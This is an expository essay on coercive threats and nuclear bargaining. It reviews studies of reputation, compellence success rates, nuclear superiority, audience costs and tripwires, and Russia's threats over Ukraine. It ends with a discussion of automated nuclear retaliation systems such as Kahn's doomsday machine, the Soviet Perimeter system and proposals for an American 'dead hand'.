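Fearon's bargaining range depends on states caring about what they get and what they would lose in a war. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager 2016) presents evidence that leaders have other concerns. They are sometimes most popular when they divide a disputed good equally, and a foreign leader's aggressive language can make a compromise look like surrender. In the territory example, A should accept 45 rather than fight. But if A's leader would lose office for accepting less than half, that offer may lead to war, even though both states would be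 better off if they avoided war.

Talk may also be more useful than these models suggest. In Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), a threatened state can stand firm or back down, but it can also build up its forces, look for new allies or strike first. A hostile statement may then be believable even if it does the state making it no direct harm, because it gives the opponent a reason to prepare. For the same reason, a resolved state may prefer to hide its intentions, as China did when it secretly sent its army into Korea.

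Most of these models treat tying hands as something leaders would want to do. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments generally avoid it because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. The signalling example also gives them a reason to avoid it. An unresolved defender that makes the pledge still has to fight one attacker in five, so it gains from pledging if its loss from war is 4 but would do better to refuse if the loss is more than 10. For a nuclear war, the pledge would be worth making only if the chance of meeting a determined attacker were very small.

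A model also cannot show that leaders interpret signals as its equilibrium requires. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found little direct evidence that they do, so for *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* they ran a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Tying hands and sinking costs both affected how resolved the politicians thought a leader was. Audience costs are harder to observe in real crises. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) explain in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that many researchers have thought them impossible to measure, because a leader who expected to be punished severely for backing down would never do it.

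## What the records of crises show, 1996 to 2026

Schelling illustrated his claims with history but did not test them. Political scientists have since read what leaders wrote during crises, counted how many threats succeeded, and asked voters how they would react to hypothetical ones. The results support some of his claims much better than others.

### Does backing down invite the next challenge?

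Schelling thought the United States had to stand firm at places like Quemoy because the Soviets would judge from its conduct there what it would do in Berlin. Jonathan Mercer tested this reasoning in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), using crises among the European powers before the First World War. He drew on psychological research suggesting that people attribute behaviour they dislike to someone's character and behaviour they like to circumstances. A government that sees an opponent back down will therefore attribute the retreat to the situation, and will not expect the opponent to back down again. On this view, a country can earn a reputation for toughness among its enemies, but hardly ever one for weakness.

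Daryl Press reached a similar result in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied how German leaders judged Britain and France before the Second World War, and how Western leaders judged the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet power grew. Press concluded that leaders judge a threat by the opponent's power and interests at stake, and pay little attention to its past retreats.

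Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in 2015 that such studies miss effects of reputation because they search only the records of crises already under way. A government that gives up one colony may convince other governments that it cares little about colonies. In a later crisis, those governments will discuss its weak interests rather than the earlier retreat. Before Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had always made a deal in such cases since Suez, most recently over Rhodesia. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would miss this reasoning.

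Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied which countries get challenged, using data on 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. A country that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. The effect remained when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times, to account for the possibility that some countries both yield often and attract challenges.

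Their other results limit Schelling's argument. A retreat raised the chance of a challenge from countries outside the original dispute by only about 60 per cent. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over something else had a much smaller effect that may have been due to chance. So giving up Quemoy might well have encouraged China to demand another island, but the Soviets would probably have learned less from it about whether the United States would defend Berlin. The political scientist Ted Hopf had already found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in less important regions.

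The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a country's actions in one place affect its reputation elsewhere. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, accepts that a country's record probably influences its adversaries, but rejects the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of later books, finds that they increasingly agree that reputation matters and are moving towards an explanation of when it matters most.

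### How often compellence works

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. It excludes threats made during a war, vague demands, and demands to accept something the threatener had already seized. The target complied fully in 87 cases, or 41 per cent, though sometimes only after the threatener had used force. Threats succeeded without any force in a little over 30 per cent of cases. Biddle cites Alexander Downes's review of five studies, which puts the success rate of compellence at about 35 per cent.

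Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had earlier judged that 57 per cent of 54 attempts to deter an attack on a third country succeeded. The comparison seems to support Schelling's view that compelling is harder than deterring. But Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein objected that many of those cases could be classed as either. Washington saw its threats to protect Taiwan as deterrence, while Beijing saw them as an attempt to make China accept its own division. Sechser avoids this problem by asking only whether a demand would change who physically holds or does what. This test is clear, but it does not settle how the two sides saw the demand.

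His data also show which threats succeeded most often.

| The threatener | Success rate | Success rate of other threats |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 36.2% | 59.6% |
| Mobilised or displayed its forces | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Was a democracy | 40.0% | 42.1% |

The second row fits the idea that costly actions persuade better than words, but does not prove it. Governments may mobilise mainly when they are serious, and a target may have other ways of telling that they are. There is less support for Schelling's rule that a compellent threat needs a deadline. Sechser found that few threats had an explicit one, because leaders like to keep their options open.

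Most of these cases are also unlike the ones Schelling wrote about. Only 20 of the 242 pairs of threatener and target were two major powers, while 114 had a major power threatening a minor one. An average over all the pairs therefore reflects cases like Japan's demands on China in the 1930s more than confrontations like the one between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

### Threats that leave no record

Military strength probably does not make threats less effective. A likelier explanation, similar to Achen and Snidal's point about deterrence, is that the strongest threats never enter the data because the target gives in before anyone makes them. Suppose a strong state and a weaker one each have disputes with 100 neighbours.

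| | Strong state | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours that concede before any threat | 60 | 10 |
| Neighbours it has to threaten | 40 | 90 |
| Threatened neighbours that give in | 10 | 36 |
| Success rate in the data | 25% | 40% |
| Share of all neighbours that give in | 70% | 46% |

The strong state gets its way far more often, but anyone who studied only explicit threats would conclude the opposite, because the opponents it still has to threaten are those who care most or have the best reasons to doubt it. Political scientists call this a selection effect. Selection can also make threats look more successful than they would if governments made them at random, since a government may not make a threat it expects to fail.

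Strong states may also demand more. A state with a 40 per cent chance of getting 40 square miles from its neighbour might arm itself and then demand 80, with the same chance of success. Its success rate would not change, but its average gain would double from 16 square miles to 32. None of the success rates in this section account for the size of the demand.

### Nuclear weapons as a means of compelling

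Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same 210 cases to test whether nuclear weapons help states coerce. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, they report that nuclear-armed states succeeded without using force 20 per cent of the time, and other states 32 per cent. After adjusting for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other differences, they estimate the probability of success at 29 per cent for nuclear-armed states and 41 per cent for others, a gap that could be due to chance. Despite the American nuclear arsenal, threats from the United States did not make North Korea release the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, Iran release the embassy hostages in 1979, or Afghanistan hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001.

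They explain this by what states usually demand. A nuclear weapon is little use for seizing a city intact or rescuing a hostage, and using one would turn much of the world against the attacker. A state trying to take something new has also managed without it so far, so it seldom has enough at stake to make a nuclear threat believable. Schelling gave a similar reason for thinking deterrence easier than compellence.

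Sechser and Fuhrmann also looked for the deliberate risk-taking that Schelling described. Nuclear-armed states displayed or mobilised their forces in 78 per cent of their cases, and other states in 74 per cent. This is a rough measure, because many troop movements create no nuclear danger. But in the forty or so failures of nuclear-armed states, leaders were mostly unwilling to take nuclear risks, even when the alternative was defeat. Sechser and Fuhrmann found serious nuclear brinkmanship in only two crises, between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 2001–02.

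Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to check whether the selection problem undermined these results. Demands over territory or leadership, which are harder to win, made up 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands and 72 per cent of other states'. This suggests that nuclear states were not picking harder fights. A statistical model that estimated both who makes threats and whose threats succeed gave much the same results. These checks help, but neither captures concessions that a target made quietly to avoid a dispute.

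Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found, to the contrary, that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He reasoned that this side would lose less in a nuclear war and so should accept a higher risk of one, like a state with missile defences in Powell's model.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) answered in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II* that the superior side had won only 10 of the 20 crises, no better than a coin toss. The coin toss comparison is unfair because many crises end in stalemate, so a side that wins half of them may still be doing much better than its opponent. Their objection to what Kroenig counts as a victory is more convincing. In 1995–96, for example, the United States sent ships towards Taiwan during Chinese military exercises,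 and China did not attack. If American nuclear weapons contributed to that outcome, they did so by deterring China, not by compelling it to do anything.

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reran Kroenig's analysis and found a mistake in how it grouped related observations. If superiority made no difference, a result at least as strong as the original would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time under Kroenig's method, but about 7% of the time after correcting the mistake and using a better method for small samples. They also questioned some of the cases, noting for example that France had no usable nuclear weapons during the Berlin crisis of 1961. A secure second-strike capability predicted victory more reliably than a larger arsenal did, though they warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few crises.

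Neither side in this argument had really counted nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, looked for cases where a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon. They found ten since 1945 and judged that three succeeded: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

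| Study | What it counts | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | Crises between nuclear-armed states | 20 | The side with more weapons is likelier to win |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Explicit military threats to compel, by any state | 210 | Nuclear-armed states do no better than others |
| Downes and Glaser | Threats to use nuclear weapons in order to compel | 10 | Three succeeded |

Studies that include the same event may still disagree about whether the threat worked. In 1956 the Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France unless they withdrew from Suez, and they did withdraw. Sechser and Fuhrmann list this as a success, but Downes and Glaser list it as a failure because the two countries probably left for other reasons. Biddle attributes the withdrawal to Eisenhower's economic and diplomatic pressure. With only ten cases, counting Suez as a success would raise the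 success rate from 30 to 40 per cent. Some datasets record the Gulf War of 1991 as a victory for the United States, although Iraq ignored the threat and American forces had to drive it out of Kuwait.

In Downes and Glaser's view, selection depends on whether the target expects a nuclear threat. If it expects one and stays in the dispute anyway, it probably cares a great deal about the outcome, so a larger arsenal will not reliably make it give in. If the threat comes as a surprise, the target has not yet taken the arsenal into account and is more likely to give in, as Japan did. They doubt that many targets concede before a threat arrives, because the threat may never come and the target can usually still give in if it does.

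The results also conflict because nuclear crises differ in kind, and a study that averages over all of them will get an answer that depends on how many of each kind it includes. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald (2019) sort crises by whether either side has a strong reason to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. Schelling's contest of resolve fits crises where nobody has much reason to strike first but events may get out of hand. Bell and Macdonald expect nuclear superiority to count for little in these crises. Where leaders are in control and neither side has reason to strike first, as in the 2017 border dispute between India and China at Doklam, they expect conventional forces to decide the outcome. They expect superiority to matter most where control is poor and one side might gain by striking first.

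Bell and Macdonald put the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented nuclear crisis, in Schelling's category. *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019) disputes this, arguing that the United States had military reasons to strike first in 1962. Ruiz and Preble, in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), base part of their case against superiority on Kennedy's judgement at the height of the crisis.

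### Public threats and the deaths of soldiers

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found little evidence of them. Leaders rarely made threats they could not back out of, and voters seemed to care more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier statement. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that an opponent had given way because a democratic leader had limited his own ability to back down.

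Experiments with voters, however, have found a penalty for empty threats. Michael Tomz (2007) asked Americans to judge how an imaginary president handled a foreign invasion. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing than when he stayed out from the start. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) showed that part of this penalty was for making the threat at all, rather than for failing to carry it out.

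The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Voters may dislike a broken threat, but not enough to make war the better choice for a president, and foreign leaders may not notice the penalty or believe in it. Real presidents can also hide a concession, as Kennedy did with the missiles in Turkey, whereas Tomz's respondents knew what had happened. Sechser's finding that democracies succeed no more often than other states counts against the claim that they have an advantage.

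The evidence for tripwires like the Berlin garrison is weaker still. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in 2021 that small tripwire forces seldom deter an attack. An attacker may overrun them and take what it wants before help arrives, and the government that sent them must decide whether to start a much larger war to get it back. The presence of about 500 American military advisers in South Korea did not deter the North from invading in 1950. In 1983 a bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, and President Reagan pulled the rest out of Lebanon within months.

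In survey experiments, Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward (2023) found that the deaths of soldiers in an attack did little to raise the American public's support for war. Public opinion is only part of the mechanism, since a President may fear for the country's reputation even if the public does not support war. The deaths could also matter without making war certain, because a defender that would lose more by conceding will accept a greater shared risk. Such a tripwire helps a government that is willing to take risks, but Sechser and Fuhrmann found that this willingness is rare. Reiter and Poast favor stationing enough troops to make the attack fail.

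### Promises not to attack

Researchers have studied assurances, or promises of restraint, much less than threats. Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2021, with support from a survey experiment, that power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its assurances harder to believe, because a strong state can always make another demand. This may partly explain why stronger states do so badly in Sechser's data.

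Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. In a 2024 article that draws on the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, he argues that targets often resist believable threats because they expect to suffer whether or not they comply. A military build-up can create that expectation. With the payoffs of the gunman example, a target should comply if it sees a 50 per cent chance of attack for defying and a 30 per cent chance for complying. If a build-up raises both chances to 60 per cent, the target should defy.

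Governments have had reason to worry that disarming will leave them open to attack. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have pointed to his fate when explaining why their country keeps its nuclear weapons.

Not all the evidence favours assurances. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford study, uses more than 124,000 archival documents to list every threat and mobilisation American presidents have used to try to compel another state since 1970. Its results cast doubt on theories about assurances, reputation, tying hands and sinking costs, and it finds no simple rule that costlier signals work better. But all its cases involve one very powerful country, whose promises Cebul and his colleagues would expect targets to distrust.

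### Russia's threats over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he publicly ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert, although American officials reported no significant change in what those forces were doing. In September, as he prepared to annex four Ukrainian regions, he promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said this was "not a bluff".

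These threats had at least two purposes. Putin wanted to keep NATO out of the war and limit the help it gave, which was mostly deterrence. He also wanted Ukraine and its supporters to accept the annexations, which was compellence. The compellence failed. Ukraine kept fighting in all four regions, and in November 2022 Russian troops withdrew from Kherson, the capital of one of them, a few weeks after Putin declared it Russian for ever. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia itself, in the Kursk region, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons then either.

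The record on deterrence is mixed. NATO governments sent no troops to fight in Ukraine and refused to enforce a no-fly zone, which would have meant shooting down Russian aircraft. President Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. But the United States and its allies supplied longer-range rocket launchers in 2022, promised modern tanks in January 2023, and delivered F-16 fighters in 2024. In November 2024 Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American long-range missiles into Russia. Putin replied by loosening Russia's published conditions for nuclear use and firing a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro. Finland and Sweden joined NATO during the war.

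The method resembled the salami tactics Schelling described. No single delivery was worth a nuclear war to Russia, and each one that passed without disaster made the next seem safer. Janice Stein, in a 2023 article on how Washington managed the danger, called the process "learning by doing". Ukraine often got a weapon months after first asking for it, so Russia's threats may have delayed aid even though they could not stop it.

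It is hard to say how much of the restraint was due to the threats. Before the invasion, when Putin had not yet made the threats, Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to defend Ukraine. The Russian arsenal itself may have deterred him, or he may have thought Ukraine was not worth any kind of war with Russia. If the arsenal was enough, a count of explicit threats would miss this success of deterrence. The nuclear danger seems to have been greatest when Russia had most to lose on the battlefield. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said later that there had been a genuine risk of Russia using smaller nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022, when its army was retreating.

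Schwartz and Horowitz report in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that scholars still disagree vigorously about whether nuclear threats are useful for anything beyond defending one's own territory. Downes and Glaser find that nuclear threats meant to compel usually fail, but they still consider the danger of nuclear compellence in Ukraine significant. *Threading the Needle* (2025) concludes that a nuclear power can coerce another by threatening a limited conventional success, but only rarely, because the restraint needed to avoid escalation makes it harder to win. It also concludes that nuclear superiority plays only a limited role in such crises.

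All of Putin's threats left the final decision with him, so Western governments could keep asking whether he would carry them out. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and that Russia has not.

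## Automatic nuclear retaliation, 1960 to 2026

A leader who makes a nuclear threat can always change his mind, and an opponent who expects him to do so has little reason to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz describe an automated nuclear launch system as one that, once someone has turned it on, could fire nuclear weapons without further human decision. In the attack game, a defender with such a system would no longer choose between losing 1 by conceding and losing 10 by retaliating, because the system would retaliate whatever the payoffs.

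### Kahn's doomsday machine

The RAND strategist Herman Kahn described the extreme case in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He supposed that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device able to destroy all human life. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device, so a Soviet leader who ordered an attack would also be killing his own people. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Air Force Magazine, 2014) reprints the passage.

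Kahn did not want anyone to build the doomsday machine. According to the magazine, he invented it to show how absurd it was to assume, as many people did in 1960, that any nuclear war would be total and unstoppable. John Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts from Kahn's work, writes that Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine was frightening and inexorable, but nobody could control it. If deterrence failed for any reason, everyone would die without anyone having a chance to intervene.

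Kahn also objected to a version that gave leaders a switch. He doubted that any Western government would spend billions to give a few people such power over the whole world. He thought most decision-makers would rather run a large risk of surprise attack than buy the machine. He had once been wary of mentioning it, in case a colonel issued a formal requirement for one, but he found that people unanimously rejected it. Ellsberg recalls that in 1961 Kahn was sure neither superpower had built such a system or ever would.

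Kahn also considered a version that would prevent smaller provocations. The United States would publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union must not do, and a well-informed computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviets would then rush to build a machine and publish a code of their own. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to have a machine, so the two countries would be like drivers in Chicken who have both pulled off their steering wheels.

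A less extreme device, the Homicide Pact Machine, would ensure that any failure of deterrence automatically destroyed both countries. Kahn remarked that practical men preferred it because the enemy's weapons, not their own, would kill them. He thought it was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

### Why secrecy matters

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine. A deranged American general sends his bombers to attack, the President fails to recall them all, and one gets through. The Soviet leader had meant to announce the machine a few days later. Strangelove, the President's scientific adviser, points out that such a machine is useless if nobody knows about it. Kubrick had discussed the story with Schelling while planning the film.

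But publicity might not have saved the world in the film. The President never wanted to attack, and a warning might not have stopped a general who had lost his mind. Once the bombers were on their way, the President did everything he could to help the Soviets shoot them down. Soviet leaders could have taken this into account and accepted his explanation, but the machine could not.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

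The Soviet Union appears to have built a similar but less drastic system in the 1980s, officially named Perimeter and sometimes called Dead Hand. The details come mainly from interviews with former Soviet officers, which *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) compares, and from the journalists David Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson. In the usual account, the system works in five stages.

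| Stage | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | A high official who fears an attack switches the system on, and duty officers go to deep bunkers | People |
| Detection | Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions | Machine |
| Contact check | After detecting an explosion, the system tests its communication links to the General Staff | Machine |
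| Transfer | If the links are dead, the system gives launch authority to the officers in the bunker | Machine |
| Launch | The officers fire command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in their silos | People, then machine |

The command rockets are modified intercontinental missiles, according to Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. An enemy who destroyed Moscow and cut the telephone lines would therefore still have to block a radio signal from a rocket in flight.

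Former officials disagree about how much of this ever existed. Some told interviewers that the Soviet Union had studied a dead hand system, and perhaps developed one, but never put it into service. Horowitz and colleagues note that these officials may have meant a fully automatic version. Others confirmed that Perimeter was active but were vague about how much it did by itself. Accounts of the timing also conflict. In one, the system waits 15 minutes to an hour for an order to halt, but in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), it transfers authority as soon as the line to the General Staff goes dead.

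Perimeter's present state is also uncertain. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, later said that it was working and had been improved, but Warrior Maven finds both claims unclear. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems, however modern they already were, but he did not say what Perimeter can do.

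### Why keep it secret?

The Soviet government did not tell the Americans about Perimeter, and so seems to have repeated the mistake in *Dr. Strangelove*. Articles about the system appeared in the early 1990s, but when Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

Former Soviet officers said that Perimeter was meant to influence their own leaders. Suppose a Soviet leader learns that American missiles may be minutes away, but cannot tell whether the alarm is genuine. If he waits and it is genuine, he may die before he can order retaliation. With Perimeter, he could switch it on and wait, because it would act only after bombs had exploded. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the missile forces, told Thompson that the system relieved politicians and commanders of sole responsibility for the decision.

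These officers had reason to present their system as sensible, but their explanation fits a secret system better than deterrence does. It also agrees with Schelling's view that a government able to retaliate after an attack can risk doubting an alarm. By the same reasoning, secrecy was bad for both sides, because the Americans would have had less reason to fear a hasty Soviet launch if they had known that Soviet leaders could wait.

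Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, think that Perimeter was also meant to stop the United States from targeting Soviet leaders. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), they write that once Washington learned of the system, the United States signalled in its doctrine that it would not target those leaders directly. If so, Perimeter began to deter the United States only after Washington knew about it.

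Perimeter was not fully automatic, because the officers in the bunker could refuse to launch. It could still have deterred an attack. An attacker who thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the system would work, and an even chance that the officers would then fire, would put the chance of retaliation at 30 per cent. In the attack game, any chance above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, is enough to deter the attacker.

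The same officers would also have been the last safeguard against a mistake. Suppose the sensors wrongly report a nuclear attack in one crisis in a hundred, and the links to Moscow fail in one in fifty. If the two faults are unrelated, they coincide in one crisis in 5,000. But a single accident, such as a Soviet warhead exploding near a communications centre, could cause both. The officers would then have to decide with nobody to ask. In 2016 RAND listed a false attack warning from Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an unintended nuclear war.

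### What the owner can still decide

An automatic launch system keeps its owner from reconsidering at the moment of firing, but the owner still decides whether to install it, when to switch it on, and whether to switch it off again. The power to switch it off hardly matters in a surprise attack that kills the leaders within minutes, because nobody is left to use it. It matters a great deal in a slow crisis over an ally, because an enemy who hears that the system is running can advance a little, wait, and count on the owner to switch it off before anything terrible happens. The system therefore adds least to the threats that are hardest to believe, such as a threat to use nuclear weapons in defense of an ally. A government seldom has trouble persuading others that it would answer a nuclear attack on its own cities.

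A machine with no off switch would meet Schelling's requirement that a commitment be hard to reverse, but Kahn found that nobody wanted one. The opponent must also see the commitment and believe it. An opponent can see a burnt bridge, but may not be able to tell a real launch machine from a fake one if they differ only by a few lines of software. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state that cannot prove it has automated its forces to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. The driver can no longer turn, but the other driver has no new reason to swerve because he cannot see that the wheel is gone.

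If the trigger is exact, the opponent knows what to avoid, but also how far he can go without retaliation. Kahn's machine would not have responded to four bombs. A more flexible program might respond to four, or to an invasion that looked like the start of something worse, but then the opponent could not be sure what would set it off.

Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, notes that leaders may lose less prestige by backing away from a crisis when the danger comes from a device outside their control, because the crisis is then less of a contest of wills. One would expect this advantage from Schelling's account of embarrassment. But Johnson also points out that an automated system gives hackers and forgers a new target. They might block a warranted launch or trigger a false one. An opponent who expects false launches has less reason to comply, because compliance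 will not keep him safe.

### How rare false launches would have to be

Suppose a country faces a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear attack each year, and an automatic launch system would lower this to 0.3 per cent. Suppose also that a false launch would be as bad as an attack, because the enemy would strike back. The system is then worth having only if the chance of a false launch is below 0.2 per cent a year, or about one false launch in 500 years.

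| | Yearly chance of disaster | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0.5% | 14% |
| Machine that never launches falsely | 0.3% | 9% |
| Machine with a 0.1% yearly chance of a false launch | 0.4% | 11% |
| Machine with a 0.2% yearly chance | 0.5% | 14% |
| Machine with a 0.5% yearly chance | 0.8% | 21% |

The owner of an automatic launch system could not learn from experience that it was safe enough. The system would have to run for about 1,500 years without a false launch before its owner could be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of one was below 0.2 per cent. Engineers can test the parts much sooner, but not under the conditions of a real nuclear war. Faults also turn up in unexpected places. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2007 a software error caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed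 the International Date Line.

The calculation changes if the machine makes a real war worse, because it may be unable to stop a war that leaders who survived the first explosions could have stopped. If this makes an attack twice as bad, the remaining 0.3 per cent chance of one counts as much as 0.6 per cent did before, and the machine is not worth having even if it never launches by mistake. Kahn's objection was close to this.

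The benefit also depends on how secure the country's forces already are. If its submarines would almost certainly survive an attack, the machine might lower the yearly risk only from 0.5 to 0.49 per cent. The country would then need to keep false launches below one in 10,000 years. Horowitz and colleagues therefore expect automation to appeal mainly to governments that doubt their ability to retaliate.

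People may dislike accidents even more than these sums suggest. Kahn described a choice between a force that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. According to John Wohlstetter, most of the people asked preferred the second force.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, later said that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut and put the odds of a real attack at 50–50. He correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors.

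A different report from Petrov might not have started a war, since his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. But the case shows how hard it would be to meet the limit of one false launch in 500 years. American warning systems also produced serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980. If such an alarm happens once a decade, a machine that fires on warning must reject at least 49 out of every 50 to stay within that limit. Petrov was at most 50 percent sure that the alarm he faced was false.

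Perimeter would not have fired because of this alarm, since no bomb had exploded on Soviet soil and the General Staff was still answering. The incident is a stronger argument against a system that retaliates on warning of a missile attack, before any missile has landed.

A human officer is not always a reliable check. In 2003 crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. They had the final say over firing but trusted a radar system that was wrong. Army researchers found that Patriot crews had in effect handed control to the machine. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Petrov's screen would have been less misleading if it had displayed what the satellite had detected, a flash, instead of a warning of a missile strike.

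### The argument over an American dead hand

In their 2019 article, Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States was running out of time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a new kind of fast cruise missile might cut it to six. They considered making American forces better able to survive a first strike, attacking first on strategic warning, or threatening opponents with equally short notice until those opponents agreed to arms control. They saw drawbacks in each, so they proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and choose among responses the President had already approved. They admitted that AI was "no panacea" and that it could not learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as a program learns Go.

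Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, explained the proposal in more detail. Soon after taking office, a President would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system would remind the President of the relevant choice if it was in manual mode, or carry out the choice itself if it was in automatic mode. In a crisis, the President could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy. To prevent errors, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

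Several independent checks would be safer than one, but different algorithms may all fail on the same false data. The President would also keep the switch, so an enemy who learned that the system was on automatic could still wonder whether it would stay there, and the machine was meant to remove that doubt. The peacetime rehearsal seems the most useful part of the plan, since Presidents do not normally take part in nuclear exercises, and it would be just as useful without an automatic mode.

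O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that Russia's new weapons had not changed the danger much. The Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over long distances, so leaders might have more time. Russia's nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, threatens coastal cities but cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington have long been a threat. O'Brien thought Russia wanted many of the new weapons so that it could get past American missile defences.

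He also argued that an automatic system would be least reliable when the United States most needed it. A Go program can see every stone on the board, but a retaliation system depends on sensors, and an enemy has every reason to feed them false data in a crisis and may destroy them once fighting starts. O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, better communications, and submarines carrying sealed orders to open if the government is destroyed. The sealed orders resemble Perimeter in leaving the decision to an officer who has lost contact with his leaders, but they don't rely on a machine to determine when that decision passes to him.

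Horowitz and colleagues were more favourable to automation in general. They thought it could help officers sort through warning data and send orders through damaged networks, which would give leaders more time. But they judged machine learning too easy to fool to be given control of nuclear weapons, and noted that there is no data from real nuclear surprise attacks to train it on. The case for an automatic launch system is therefore strongest for a country whose leaders and forces might not survive a first strike. The United States could spend the same money on better protecting its own leaders and forces, without adding a new way for a war to start by mistake.

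### Promises to keep a human in control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a person involved in every step essential to informing or carrying out a President's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon officials at first found his proposal for such a statement odd because they could not see why anyone would automate the decision.

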